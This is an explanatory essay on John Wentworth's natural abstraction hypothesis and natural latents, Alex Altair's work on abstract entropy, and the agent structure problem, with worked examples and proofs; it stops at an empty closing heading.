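# Alex Altair and John Wentworth's Natural Abstraction Hypothesis

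## Wentworth's hypothesis, and what Altair has written about it

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world lends itself to certain simple summaries, and that many different kinds of mind will come to use roughly the same ones. On this view, a neural network or an alien that had to get by in the same world as humans would probably also arrive at concepts like "tree" and "temperature". John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to), stated the hypothesis in its usual form in 2021.

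Alex Altair is a researcher in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how one works. According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, he is independent and leads Dovetail, a small research group. He was formerly a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a scholar in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The hypothesis is Wentworth's, but Altair has worked on related problems, mainly how to define entropy in the abstract and when a system that behaves like an agent must also have an agent's internal structure.

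### A claim about the world and a claim about minds

LessWrong, the web forum that hosts most of this work, reproduces Wentworth's 2021 statement of the hypothesis on its *Natural Abstraction* page. The statement has two parts. The first, about the world, is that for most systems, the information that matters "far away" from the system is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, meaning that it takes far fewer numbers to write down. Wentworth adds that these short summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. The second part, about minds, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to reason with approximately the same summaries.

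Wentworth's own example is a water bottle, which he described in a May 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The bottle contains about a mole of particles, around 10²³, but describing its position and orientation takes only six numbers, plus a few more for the lid. The motions of individual molecules make no difference to anyone across the room.

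Wentworth explains why so much information drops out with a result he calls the telephone theorem. In a universe like ours, things directly affect only what is near them, so any influence on a distant place has to pass through every layer in between. Noise at each layer wipes out information. In the limit of many layers, the only information that still matters is information that survives each step almost perfectly. The distance need not be spatial, since the theorem works for any nested series of boundaries that influence has to cross. Different information can also survive in different directions. Filan raised the case of a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that each beam would carry its own abstraction that exists only in that patch of the world.

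That argument supports the first part of the hypothesis. The second part is harder, and Wentworth told Filan that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge. He also recognised that good performance alone could not explain convergence, because a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt the results before output and behave optimally with nothing but noise in between. He guessed that agents come to share concepts because evolution and machine learning favour solutions that keep working when the data or the internal settings change a little.

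Wentworth's favourite evidence is how babies learn words. A baby gets the idea of "apple" after someone shows it an apple once or twice while saying the word. By Wentworth's rough count, there are two to the power of two to the million ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, so picking out the right one by brute force would take about two to the million labelled examples. Babies must therefore begin with a strong sense of which groupings a word might refer to. This seems right, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because the baby and the parent have the same kind of brain, and their shared sense of what counts as a concept could come from that.

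### Why the question matters for alignment

Two minds can make all the same predictions and still represent the world in completely different ways. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to understand or steer an AI system. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives two examples.

One is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The essay argues that reducing a network to a simpler equivalent circuit is conceptually easy, and that most of the value for alignment comes from matching some structure inside the network to a thing in the world that a person would recognise. This requires translating between the network's concepts and a person's, and a faithful translation may not exist.

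The other case is what alignment researchers call the pointers problem. People cared about friends and trees long before anybody had heard of quantum fields, so human values take human concepts as their inputs. An AI system pursuing those values needs the same concepts, or at least something it can translate into them, and its own goals must be defined in terms of those concepts, which takes more than a model of what humans believe. If the hypothesis is true, much of this problem is already solved, since the system will have the concepts anyway. Wentworth said on AXRP that a good theory of abstraction would also shrink the search enormously, because nobody would have to consider every possible value function over quantum fields.

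Wentworth gave Filan one more reason, the one closest to Altair's interests. There is no special physical barrier between an agent and its surroundings, so people who divide the world into an agent and its environment are already using an abstraction. Wentworth suspects that someone who first has a theory of abstraction will develop a theory of agents much faster.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) contains the most developed mathematics for these ideas. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who use probability to model the same environment. Each model contains observables, which both agents can see, and latent variables, which an agent does not see but uses to explain what it does see. They look for conditions under which Alice can be sure that one of her latent variables is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his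 could work out the value of hers.

Split the observables into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent. Whatever the two parts reveal about each other, they reveal by way of it.
- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is $X_2$ alone.

Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, though neither agent knows this, and is tossed 1,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 results and $X_2$ the other 500. The latent variable is the coin's bias. Each half should contain about 150 heads, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 10$, so the share of heads in either half is usually within about two percentage points of 30%. The bias is approximately redundant because either half alone gives a decent estimate of it.

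Mediation means that the two halves carry no information about each other once the bias is known. An observer who starts out thinking every bias equally likely expects 250 heads in the second half. If she sees 150 heads in the first half, she then expects about 150 in the second, so without knowing the bias she learns about one half from the other. If she is told that the bias is 30% heads, she expects 150 heads in the second half whatever happened in the first.

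Redundancy holds only approximately here, because no finite run of tosses reveals the coin's exact bias. Strictly, each half determines only a rounded version, such as the bias to the nearest ten percentage points. But someone who knows only the rounded figure can still learn from the first half roughly where in that range the bias lies, which helps a little in predicting the second half, so mediation fails slightly. Coarser rounding improves redundancy but weakens mediation, and finer rounding does the reverse. Wentworth and Lorell, who use a die instead of a coin, present their version as an intuitive example. They note that splitting 1,000 rolls into two halves gives much better guarantees than treating each roll as a separate observable, because their error bound grows with the number of observables.

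### The theorem and its proof

The central theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $A$, and $B$ is a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, then $B$ is a function of $A$. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams that also track approximation errors. A few lines of algebra are enough to prove the exact case when $B$ is discrete.

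1. Write $B = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.
2. Fix some value $A = a$. Given that value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent as well.
3. Both of those are $B$. So, given $A = a$, $B$ is independent of itself, and for every value $b$
$$P(B=b \mid A=a) = P(B=b \mid A=a)^2.$$
4. The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. Given $A = a$, then, $B$ takes a single value with certainty, which is what it means for $B$ to be a function of $A$.

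Now let $B$ be Alice's natural latent and $A$ any latent of Bob's that mediates between the same two observables. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, though his may also contain other information. If Bob's latent is natural too, it is also a function of Alice's, so the two are equivalent and each can be recovered from the other. Suppose Bob is a neural network with messy internals that has learned to predict the coin. If an interpretability researcher finds activations that mediate between the two halves, they know that those activations encode the bias, at least approximately, without having to understand the rest of the network.

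The converse also holds. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. So if Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of $X_1$. By the same reasoning, it must be a function of $X_2$. This is the redundancy condition, so among latents that mediate, only the natural ones have the guarantee.

The theorem's conclusion still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median result (in effect, which face came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Given the second batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the first batch's median is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins so close to fair that either face could come up more often. The theorem then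 guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

The guarantee depends on some substantial assumptions. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the proof takes the equation $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ from Alice's model and applies it in Bob's, where it is sure to hold only if both models assign the observables the same probabilities. They must also agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and Bob must have some latent that fully explains the connection between the two parts. They may disagree about everything else, and they may have learned what they know from different sources. Still, agreement on the same observables is a strong assumption for a human and an AI system with different senses and different training.

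Many pairs of variables have no natural latent, even an approximate one. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined from each part of a system alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium, because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent given that reading.

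The theorem is therefore weaker than the hypothesis. It shows that if Alice has a natural latent, any Bob who meets the conditions has the information needed to reconstruct it. The paper gives reasons to think Bob will also use that latent as a concept of his own, but does not prove it. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it should be useful to a system whose predictions must pass through a narrow channel. It is also the largest redundant quantity, so it should be useful to a system that must avoid relying on any single input. Both reasons are plausible, but how strongly they apply depends on the pressures a given mind is under.

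### Altair's public record on the hypothesis

Altair has published very little about any of this. There is no known essay by him on the hypothesis, and no known comment by him on Wentworth's posts about it, though there may be some among the comments that appear only on LessWrong. LessWrong's page on natural abstraction lists dozens of posts, and none of those with a single named author is his.

Altair's comments on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, are mostly about optimisation and agency. The page *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*, as it stood in September 2025, contains nothing on natural abstractions. In one related remark, he writes that he strongly holds the distinction between optimisation and agents "as carving nature at its joint". He uses "optimisation" to mean just a state moving up some ordering, whereas an agent has a utility function, which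 it needs in order to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. The phrase about nature's joint implies that at least some distinctions already exist in the world, an idea Wentworth would welcome. But Altair does not make that connection there, and his remark does not imply anything about whether other minds would draw the same distinction.

Altair knows Wentworth's work, and mentions in his March 2025 *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that the group read "John's natural latents posts" together, but he doesn't evaluate them. In the same report, he acknowledges that his own research had produced no result after three years. Wentworth's influence is easier to see in Altair's formal statement of the agent structure problem, which opens with a 2022 post by Wentworth, as Dovetail's *Our Writings* page shows.

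The only piece on that page about the hypothesis itself is an attack on it by Alfred Harwood, one of Altair's fellows. It doesn't establish Altair's position. In *About this wiki*, the introduction to Dovetail's online research agenda, Altair says that he wrote the whole wiki himself when it was created, and that other people working under Dovetail will have their own beliefs and priorities. Daniel C's *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, a dialogue from the same fellowship, thanks Altair for feedback, but this is also little evidence of his position.

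The closest thing to an opinion from Altair is second-hand. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood (2024) reports that Altair suggested, in conversation, a way to reconcile the hypothesis with the fact that agents want different things. Harwood warns that this is "not an exact quote or fully fleshed-out".

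## Entropy and the choice of macrostates, 2022 to 2023

Two years before Harwood reported that conversation, Altair published a long essay, *Introduction to abstract entropy* (October 2022). He was studying optimisation, which he describes in a footnote as roughly a decrease in entropy, and he wrote the essay because he found the existing explanations of entropy poor. He thanks Wentworth and others for feedback. The essay explains how to measure the size of a set of possible states but leaves open which states to group together. Wentworth's theory of abstraction is largely about that choice.

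Altair defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to tell it apart from every other state in a given set. This number depends only on how many states are in the set and the agreed way of describing them, not on heat, energy or randomness.

### Labels and questions

One way to tell states apart is to give each a label made of 0s and 1s, using the shortest labels first. The entropy of a state is then the length of its label. There is one empty label, two labels of length one, four of length two, and so on. Short labels are rare, so low-entropy states are rare in any system. Altair thinks this is also why people associate low entropy with order. Ordered states are a small set that people happen to care about, so they get the short labels.

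His main example is a Rubik's Cube. It has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements, so an arbitrary one takes about 65 bits to specify ($\log_2(4.3 \times 10^{19}) \approx 65.2$). The solved cube can have the empty label and an entropy of zero. The twelve arrangements a single quarter-turn away (six faces, two directions) can have the next twelve binary labels, from 0 to 101, which gives them entropies of one to three bits.

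The other way is to ask yes/no questions, as in the children's game *Guess Who?*, where each player tries to work out which card the other has picked. The best questions rule out half of the remaining cards, so identifying one card among 16 takes four questions, and identifying one among $W$ takes about $\log_2 W$. Every card now has the same nonzero entropy.

Altair finds this method more useful for macrostates. A microstate is a fully specified state of a system, such as a particular arrangement of a Rubik's Cube, and a macrostate is a set of microstates. The macrostate "one move from solved" contains 12 microstates, so its entropy is $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits. "One face solved" contains vastly more, so its entropy is much higher. For a box of gas, one would measure the temperature, count the microstates consistent with it and take the logarithm.

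Shortest-first labels average about two bits less than $\log_2 W$, so the average for the cube is roughly 63.3 bits. The two methods differ because where a label ends is itself information. Someone given the complete label "0" can see where it ends, but a player who gets one answer at a time can't tell whether "0" is the whole label or the start of "01" without a third possible answer, "all done". Avoiding the third answer requires that no label be the beginning of another.

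This rule matters when some states are more likely than others. Altair imagines a friend who picks the Susan card half the time, which makes "Is it Susan?" a good first question. Suppose there are four other cards, each with probability 1/8. Identifying Susan takes one question, and identifying any other card takes three, because two more questions are needed to choose among the four. The average is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 2$ questions, compared with $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ for five equally likely cards.

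In general, the best label for a state $x$ has one bit for each halving needed to get from 1 down to its probability $p(x)$, which is $\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$ bits. The average length is then

$$H = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

This is Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory. The average length of real labels can equal it only if every probability is a power of one half. For example, two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, but telling them apart takes one whole yes-or-no question.

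### What is subjective and what is not

Altair calls entropy subjective in the sense that it depends on an agreed way of describing states. Someone could relabel the states of a Rubik's Cube so that a thoroughly scrambled arrangement had zero entropy and the solved one had 65 bits. But once people agree on a scheme, the entropy of each state is fixed.

No scheme can make the average label shorter than the shortest-first rule does. Only 2,047 labels have ten bits or fewer, so ten bits can't pick out a typical arrangement of the cube under any scheme.

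He makes a similar point about questions. The number of times one can cut a set in half is objective, but where to cut is arbitrary. Take four states, A, B, C and D. If the first question separates A and B from C and D, the second could separate A and C from B and D, or A and D from B and C. The entropy is two bits either way. A bit also doesn't have to be located in any particular place. If the states of a box are the different numbers of balls it could contain, "odd or even?" is a valid question, and removing any one ball changes the answer.

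Altair also says that a macrostate could in theory be any subset of the states, but that people usually care about a particular subset because of a property they can observe on a large scale. In the comments, he adds that even the set of possible states reflects what somebody knows, since the world is in only one state at a time and the others are those the observer hasn't ruled out. Each possible result of a measurement then defines a macrostate, made up of the states consistent with that result.

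### The dispute over the name

Adam Scherlis objected in the comments that Altair had found the right general concept but given the name "entropy" to the wrong part of it. In physics and information theory, entropy is a property of a whole probability distribution, calculated as the average of $\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$ over all the states. The value for a single state has other names, such as "surprisal". Altair calls this single-state value entropy, so he has to call the usual quantity "average entropy".

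Altair replied that an average is usually the same kind of thing as what it averages, so an average number of apples is still a number of apples. But Scherlis pointed out that the probabilities enter the formula twice, once as weights and once inside the logarithm. If the weights come from one distribution and the logarithms from another, the result is cross-entropy instead. Altair said this made sense, and explained that in his approach the labels come first and need not depend on probabilities.

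He had two further reasons for his choice. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, applies to single objects, and people in that field sometimes call it algorithmic entropy. He also wanted to define optimisation for individual microstates, so each one needed a number. He was open to another name and liked "description length" best, but the essay still has its original definition.

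Nate Soares of MIRI admired the essay but was also unsure about the name. During the discussion he came to think that Kolmogorov complexity itself was the flawed concept, because it counts only the shortest description of a thing and ignores how many other short ones there are. By December 2022 he had made this argument in a post, *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, which appears on LessWrong's *Entropy* page.

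Scherlis seems right about how other fields use the word. But under either convention, the entropy of a macrostate whose microstates are equally likely is the logarithm of their number.

### Continuous states

All of this assumes a finite number of states, but physical models usually include quantities, such as position, that can take any value in a range. No finite number of yes/no questions can identify an arbitrary real number between 0 and 1, so its entropy is infinite. Altair's follow-up, *Dealing with infinite entropy* (March 2023), describes two ways to work around this problem.

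The first is to count the bits needed to locate the value within a range one unit long, instead of exactly. If the probability density at $x$ is 1/4, the value is as hard to locate as one spread evenly over four units, which takes two halvings. A density of 1/2 takes one halving, and a density of 1 takes none. The general formula is $h(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$, where $p$ is now a density. This is called differential entropy, and it is negative wherever the density is above 1.

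The second is to approximate the continuous range with more and more separate points and track the ordinary entropy. Altair finds that it splits into three terms: the differential entropy, a finite term that depends on how the points are packed, and a term that grows without limit but depends only on the number of points. Two distributions approximated in the same way share the growing term, so it cancels when they are compared, and one can say how many more bits the first takes than the second. Altair compares this to people who live at the top of skyscrapers and have never seen the ground. They can't say how tall any building is, and the buildings may all be infinitely tall, but they can count the storeys between one roof and another.

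The observer still has to choose what to measure. Suppose one machine cuts square tiles with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, and another cuts them with sides between 1 and 2 metres. The side lengths have the same differential entropy for both machines, but the areas have two bits more for the second machine, because squaring spreads large values further apart than small ones.

### Which macrostates are natural?

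Altair does not mention natural abstractions or connect his macrostates to Wentworth's theory in either post. The two are easy to connect, though, because grouping microstates into macrostates keeps some information about a system and discards the rest, as an abstraction does.

Wentworth had encountered the same freedom of choice in an early post, *What is Abstraction?* (2019). The post starts with a detailed model of a system and a set of questions about it, and defines the abstract model as the information needed to answer those questions. Wentworth sees that this definition is too permissive, because any summary counts as an abstraction if one may choose the questions to suit it. He answers that the questions in some large sets all require roughly the same information, and that the system determines which sets these are. For a gas near equilibrium, the temperature, the volume and the number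 of particles are enough to predict any other large-scale measurement, such as pressure.

A commenter on that post tested the idea with MD5, a procedure that turns any string of text into a scrambled-looking number. Suppose two friends want as many DNA strings as possible whose MD5 number is prime, and call such strings "ana". A laboratory could check for this property, and it is useful to anybody with that goal. The same commenter described all abstractions as subsets of the possible states of the universe, which is almost exactly how Altair describes a macrostate. Someone replied, agreeing that usefulness depends on goals but arguing that some information is useful for far more goals than other information. For example, writing DNA as a string of four letters helps with nearly anything one might want to do with DNA, while knowing which strings are "ana" helps with very little.

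A toy example, which comes from neither Altair nor Wentworth, shows why entropy can't determine this choice. A system consists of three random bits, so it has eight equally likely states. At each step, the first bit stays the same and fresh coin tosses replace the other two.

Someone who groups the states by their first bit gets two macrostates of four states each, and each macrostate has an entropy of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Grouping by the second bit also gives two macrostates of four states with 2 bits each. But the first bit tells an observer which half of the eight states the system will be in later, and the second bit tells them nothing about that. Altogether there are 35 ways to divide eight states into two groups of four, and entropy makes no distinction between them:

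| Way of dividing the states | How many such divisions | Entropy of each macrostate | Information about the later state |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the first bit | 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Partly in line with the first bit, such as by the majority of the three bits | 16 | 2 bits | about 0.19 bits |
| Unrelated to the first bit, such as by the second bit | 18 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The first bit is also a natural latent between the earlier and the later state. Either state alone determines its value, and once that value is known, neither state gives any further information about the other. The earlier value of the second bit meets neither condition, since it can't be recovered from the later state and doesn't account for the first bit, which the two states share.

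Altair intends his definition to work this way. He says that the structure and contents of the set don't matter, and that entropy makes sense even for a system with no laws of motion. The laws of motion single out the first bit here, and a count of states doesn't include them.

Even so, the first bit is natural only between those two times. If a camera had photographed the second bit before the coin toss replaced it, the second bit would be a natural latent between the photograph and the earlier state. Which macrostate is natural therefore depends on both the dynamics and which parts of the world someone chooses to compare.

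Wentworth's own example is the average energy of an isolated gas. Collisions soon make each molecule's earlier position useless for prediction, but the energy stays the same, so it is the part of the gas's state that still matters much later. Energy is like the first bit, and the molecules' positions are like the other two.

The analogy is imperfect because a gas has no source of new randomness like the coin tosses. In classical physics, a gas's exact state determines its exact later state, so the old details are scrambled but never erased, and an observer with unlimited precision and computing power could still use them. Average energy therefore captures the information that the earlier state gives about the later one only approximately, and only for observers who measure with limited precision.

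## From agent behaviour to agent structure, 2023 to 2025

Three months after his post on infinite entropy, Altair published *My research agenda in agent foundations* (June 2023). His definition of entropy had deliberately left out the laws of the world, and in the agenda he asks whether particular properties of our universe would help to build a richer theory of optimisation and agents. He lists locality (the limit on direct influence behind Wentworth's telephone theorem), conservation of energy, the fact that entropy doesn't decrease, and ergodicity (roughly, that a system left alone for long enough passes through all the states open to it). He leaves the question open and doesn't mention abstraction here.

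Altair reasons that a process that reaches its goal in a wide range of worlds would have to build a model of which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly, which would make it something like an agent. Another question on his list, a version of an older problem, is how to prove this.

### The problem before Altair

Scott Garrabrant, another agent foundations researcher, had asked in August 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, as LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page records. Two years later Wentworth proposed a wider search for selection theorems, which show that systems selected for some behaviour must have some internal property. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (September 2022), he explained which selection theorem he most wanted, after Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who beat him to it.

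The premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. The desired conclusion is that the system very likely contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth defines a search process as a component that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan. It needn't try out every action. The world model and the search process must both be modules, which exchange information with the rest of the system only through their inputs and outputs.

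Wentworth gives no credit for proving that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains why Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem falls short of his standard. They proved that every optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state of the system it controls and then acts on that state, but the regulator itself may not work this way. Wentworth fixes the theorem by adding an information bottleneck, which can force the regulator to use a model.

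One commenter on the 2022 post doubted that the two modules have to be separate. A program could start with any plan, then repeatedly sample several possible world models and score how well each fits the data. Each time, it would nudge the plan towards what would work in each model, giving more weight to the models that fit better. In the long run it should reach the same plan as a program that models first and plans afterwards, but it would never store an overall picture of the world. It would also need more computation, and the commenter thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate the two jobs. That seems more promising to prove than the original claim, which is probably false without some limit on resources.

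### Altair's loose formalism

In early 2024 Altair led a team of six, including Harwood, on the problem at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. They did not find a theorem. In April he published *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an attempt to state what a theorem would be about. His working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a world model, a planning module and a representation of values.

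Altair says he has neither a theorem nor a conjecture. A conjecture is a mathematical statement that is either true or false, and he has said what sort of thing most of his objects are but has not defined them. Dovetail later adopted the term "pre-formal conjecture" on its wiki.

The setting is a loop between a policy and an environment. At each step, the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action. The environment then receives the action, updates its state and outputs the next observation. Altair uses "policy" as a neutral word for something that may or may not be an agent. The split between policy and environment is a simplification, because real agents are part of the world they act on.

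Altair then takes a class of environments and a class of policies, and runs every policy in every environment. The environments have to be diverse, because if they were all mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" would always succeed, though nobody would call it an agent. The policy class has to describe how policies work internally as well as what they do, and it should include lookup tables, utility maximisers and whatever real machine-learning models turn out to be.

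Each policy gets a score based on the states its environments pass through. Altair thinks expected utility is the most natural score, perhaps with more weight on environments that have short descriptions. He points out that high-scoring policies aren't necessarily utility maximisers, since a policy can do well by some utility function while following a quite different strategy. He then discards the policies that score too low and asks what the rest have in common.

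Some of the survivors may be lookup tables. A lookup table lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, so it can copy any policy's behaviour for a fixed number of steps without a model or a plan. But even with only two possible observations, a table covering 20 steps needs $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{20} = 2{,}097{,}150$ rows, and each further step roughly doubles that number. Altair therefore limits a policy's description length. A policy that performs as well as the table within that limit has to compress the table somehow, and he hopes to find agent structure in the compression.

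One of the later fellowship posts listed on *Our Writings* discusses this filter. Its starting intuition is that, with enough entries, a lookup table needs a longer program than one that computes the function. This holds when the entries follow a pattern, but a table of random entries usually can't be produced by a shorter program. Altair also suggests a different filter, enlarging the class of environments until a given finite table runs out of rows, while an agent may be able to generalise.

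Either limit can be too strict. A very short program can't perform well at anything, so the length limit must allow at least one real agent. Only finitely many scores are possible in a fixed number of steps, so a threshold that kept rising would eventually eliminate every policy. Altair therefore measures how far each policy falls short of the ideal score.

Write $\ell(\pi)$ for the description length of a policy $\pi$, $\delta_T(\pi)$ for its shortfall after $T$ steps, and $S(\pi)$ for its degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair wants a function $f$ such that, for every policy,

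$$S(\pi) \ge f\big(\ell(\pi),\, \delta_T(\pi),\, T\big).$$

Anyone who knew a machine-learning model's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then work out the least agent structure it must contain. The function $f = 0$ satisfies the inequality trivially, so the hope is to find one that approaches 1 as the run gets longer, the shortfall shrinks and the length limit tightens.

Altair allows that there may be no such function. Some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure, or the answer might depend on the order of the limits. He says he would find a disproof equally exciting. Dovetail's wiki page *Agent structure problem* gives a practical reason why a disproof would matter. If the idea is false, some systems could perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and those systems should be less dangerous.

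The length limit rules out long policies, but a short policy, such as the left-wall rule, needn't be an agent. Excluding non-agents therefore depends mostly on the environments, and the inequality has no definite meaning until someone defines $S$.

Altair suggests that the score could account for Wentworth's "far-away parts of the world" by judging policies on parts of the environment further and further from them, with that distance included in the limit. This would require a notion of distance, which his environments don't have. He left distance out because he suspects that a single fixed choice of score would still show the essential behaviour.

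If the formalism included distance, it would have a clear place for natural abstractions. By the telephone theorem, only a few summaries of what happens near a policy matter far away. A policy that had to steer distant things under a tight length limit would therefore benefit from modelling only those summaries. Nobody has proved this, and Altair's post does not propose it.

### How much a controller has to know

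A theorem covers one small part of the problem. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd compared controllers that observe a system before acting on it and controllers that don't. *Proof Explained*, the sequel to a December 2025 post on their theorem, treats it as a selection theorem and calls the first kind of controller "sighted" and the second "blind".

Let $X$ be the state of the system beforehand, $A$ the controller's action and $Y$ the state afterwards. Let $B$ be the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. Then

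$$H(X) - H(Y) \le B + I(X;A).$$

The last term is the mutual information between state and action, which is the number of bits someone would learn about the state by seeing only the action. So a controller that beats the best blind controller by some number of bits must have at least that many bits of information about the system.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, their longer paper, uses the running example of a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. If the bit starts fair, its entropy is 1, and it stays fair whether a blind controller leaves it, flips it or tosses a coin to decide. Starting with a biased bit doesn't help, since flipping it only swaps the two probabilities and flipping it at random makes it less predictable, so $B = 0$.

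A sighted controller flips the bit whenever it reads 1. The bit always ends up as 0, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. The action also reveals the bit's original value, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the two sides of the inequality are equal. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends up as 0 only 90% of the time and keeps about 0.47 bits of entropy. Its entropy then falls by about 0.53 bits, which again equals the information the action carries about the original state.

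The proof depends on the fact that whenever a sighted controller takes a particular action $a$, it acts exactly as a blind controller that always takes $a$ would.

1. The only difference is the starting distribution, which is now the distribution of $X$ given $a$. Since $B$ covers every starting distribution, $H(X \mid a) - H(Y \mid a) \le B$.
2. Averaging over the actions gives $H(X \mid A) - H(Y \mid A) \le B$.
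3. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so $H(Y) \ge H(Y \mid A) \ge H(X \mid A) - B$.
4. Therefore $H(X) - H(Y) \le H(X) - H(X \mid A) + B$, and $H(X) - H(X \mid A)$ is the mutual information.

The inequality often accounts for only part of what a controller knows. In an example from *Proof Explained*, a computer picks a random string of five bits and the controller names a string. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. A controller that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits. A blind controller can reduce entropy by up to 1 bit, which it does if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111 and the controller always names 11111. The theorem therefore implies that the sighted controller has at least $2.17 - 1 = 1.17$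 bits of information, although it actually has four.

The theorem detects more in a harsher environment, where a wrong guess scrambles the string and blind controllers can't reduce entropy at all. Given only strings that end in 1, the same sighted controller always guesses correctly, and the theorem detects all four bits.

### From information to shared concepts

Having information about a system is much less than having a model of it. A wire from the sensor to the switch or a two-row lookup table would control the fair bit perfectly, but neither represents what flipping does or can compare possible actions. The theorem therefore can't distinguish agents from the lookup tables that Altair wants to exclude. It also doesn't involve a goal, since a controller that always leaves the bit as 1 reduces entropy just as much. *Proof Explained* proposes further work to address both gaps by showing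 that a policy models the system's dynamics as well as its state, and by restating the result in terms of expected utility.

A proof that successful policies contain world models would not establish Wentworth's hypothesis. Suppose two controllers each have a perfect model of a two-bit system. One stores the two bits. The other stores the first bit and whether the second matches it. Either representation can be computed from the other, and the controllers can plan equally well, but they use different variables. Both would satisfy a theorem that guaranteed a world model. Showing that they must use the same variables would require more, such as the conditions for a natural latent and a reason why minds favour variables that meet them.

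The choice of variables also matters to the agent structure problem. As in the pointers problem, Wentworth expects the goal that the search process takes as input to refer to latent variables in the world model.

### Is "agent" itself a natural concept?

The wiki applies a form of the natural-abstraction idea to its own subject. *Agent* describes an agent as having a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism for choosing actions, such as planning. It argues that this concept "carves nature at its joints", and offers as evidence that several lines of inquiry have converged on it.

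The page does not name the lines, but Altair's other work includes likely candidates. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* discusses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. In the 2024 post, Altair finds the same loop between policy and environment in AIXI, in standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning, and in parts of control theory.

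These sources are not very independent of one another, so their agreement is weak evidence. AIXI combines reward maximisation with Bayesian updating over all computable environments, so most of its parts come from older theories of decision and learning, which the textbooks also teach. Control theory is better evidence, because engineers had practical reasons to separate a controller from the thing it controls. But many controllers have no planning module or explicit values, so the agreement covers only some of the five parts. All these researchers are also human, and they began with the everyday idea of a person doing something on purpose, which is one of the wiki's glosses on "agent". Wentworth's example of babies learning words is weak evidence about other kinds of mind for the same reason.

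A theorem would be stronger evidence. The wiki argues that if the agent structure problem has a positive answer, there will be good reason to think the definition of "agent" in the proof is natural. Altair compares this to how Claude Shannon persuaded people to adopt his measure of information by deriving it from a few intuitive axioms. The comparison is fair as long as the theorem's premises don't already contain the definition. For instance, a theorem that assumes a sharp split between policy and environment could not show that agents naturally have boundaries.

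In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair writes that he is "pretty sure" there is a nature-carving concept of corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction. He expects to find it through mathematics, without experiments. He models this approach on computability theory, much of which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

One commenter on that post objected at length that a theory of agency can be tested against humans and current AI systems, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. Another replied that much scientific progress has come from this kind of thinking, citing information theory and Einstein's thought experiments. The objection still has force here because it remains to be shown whether agency has a similarly neat definition.

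### Results so far

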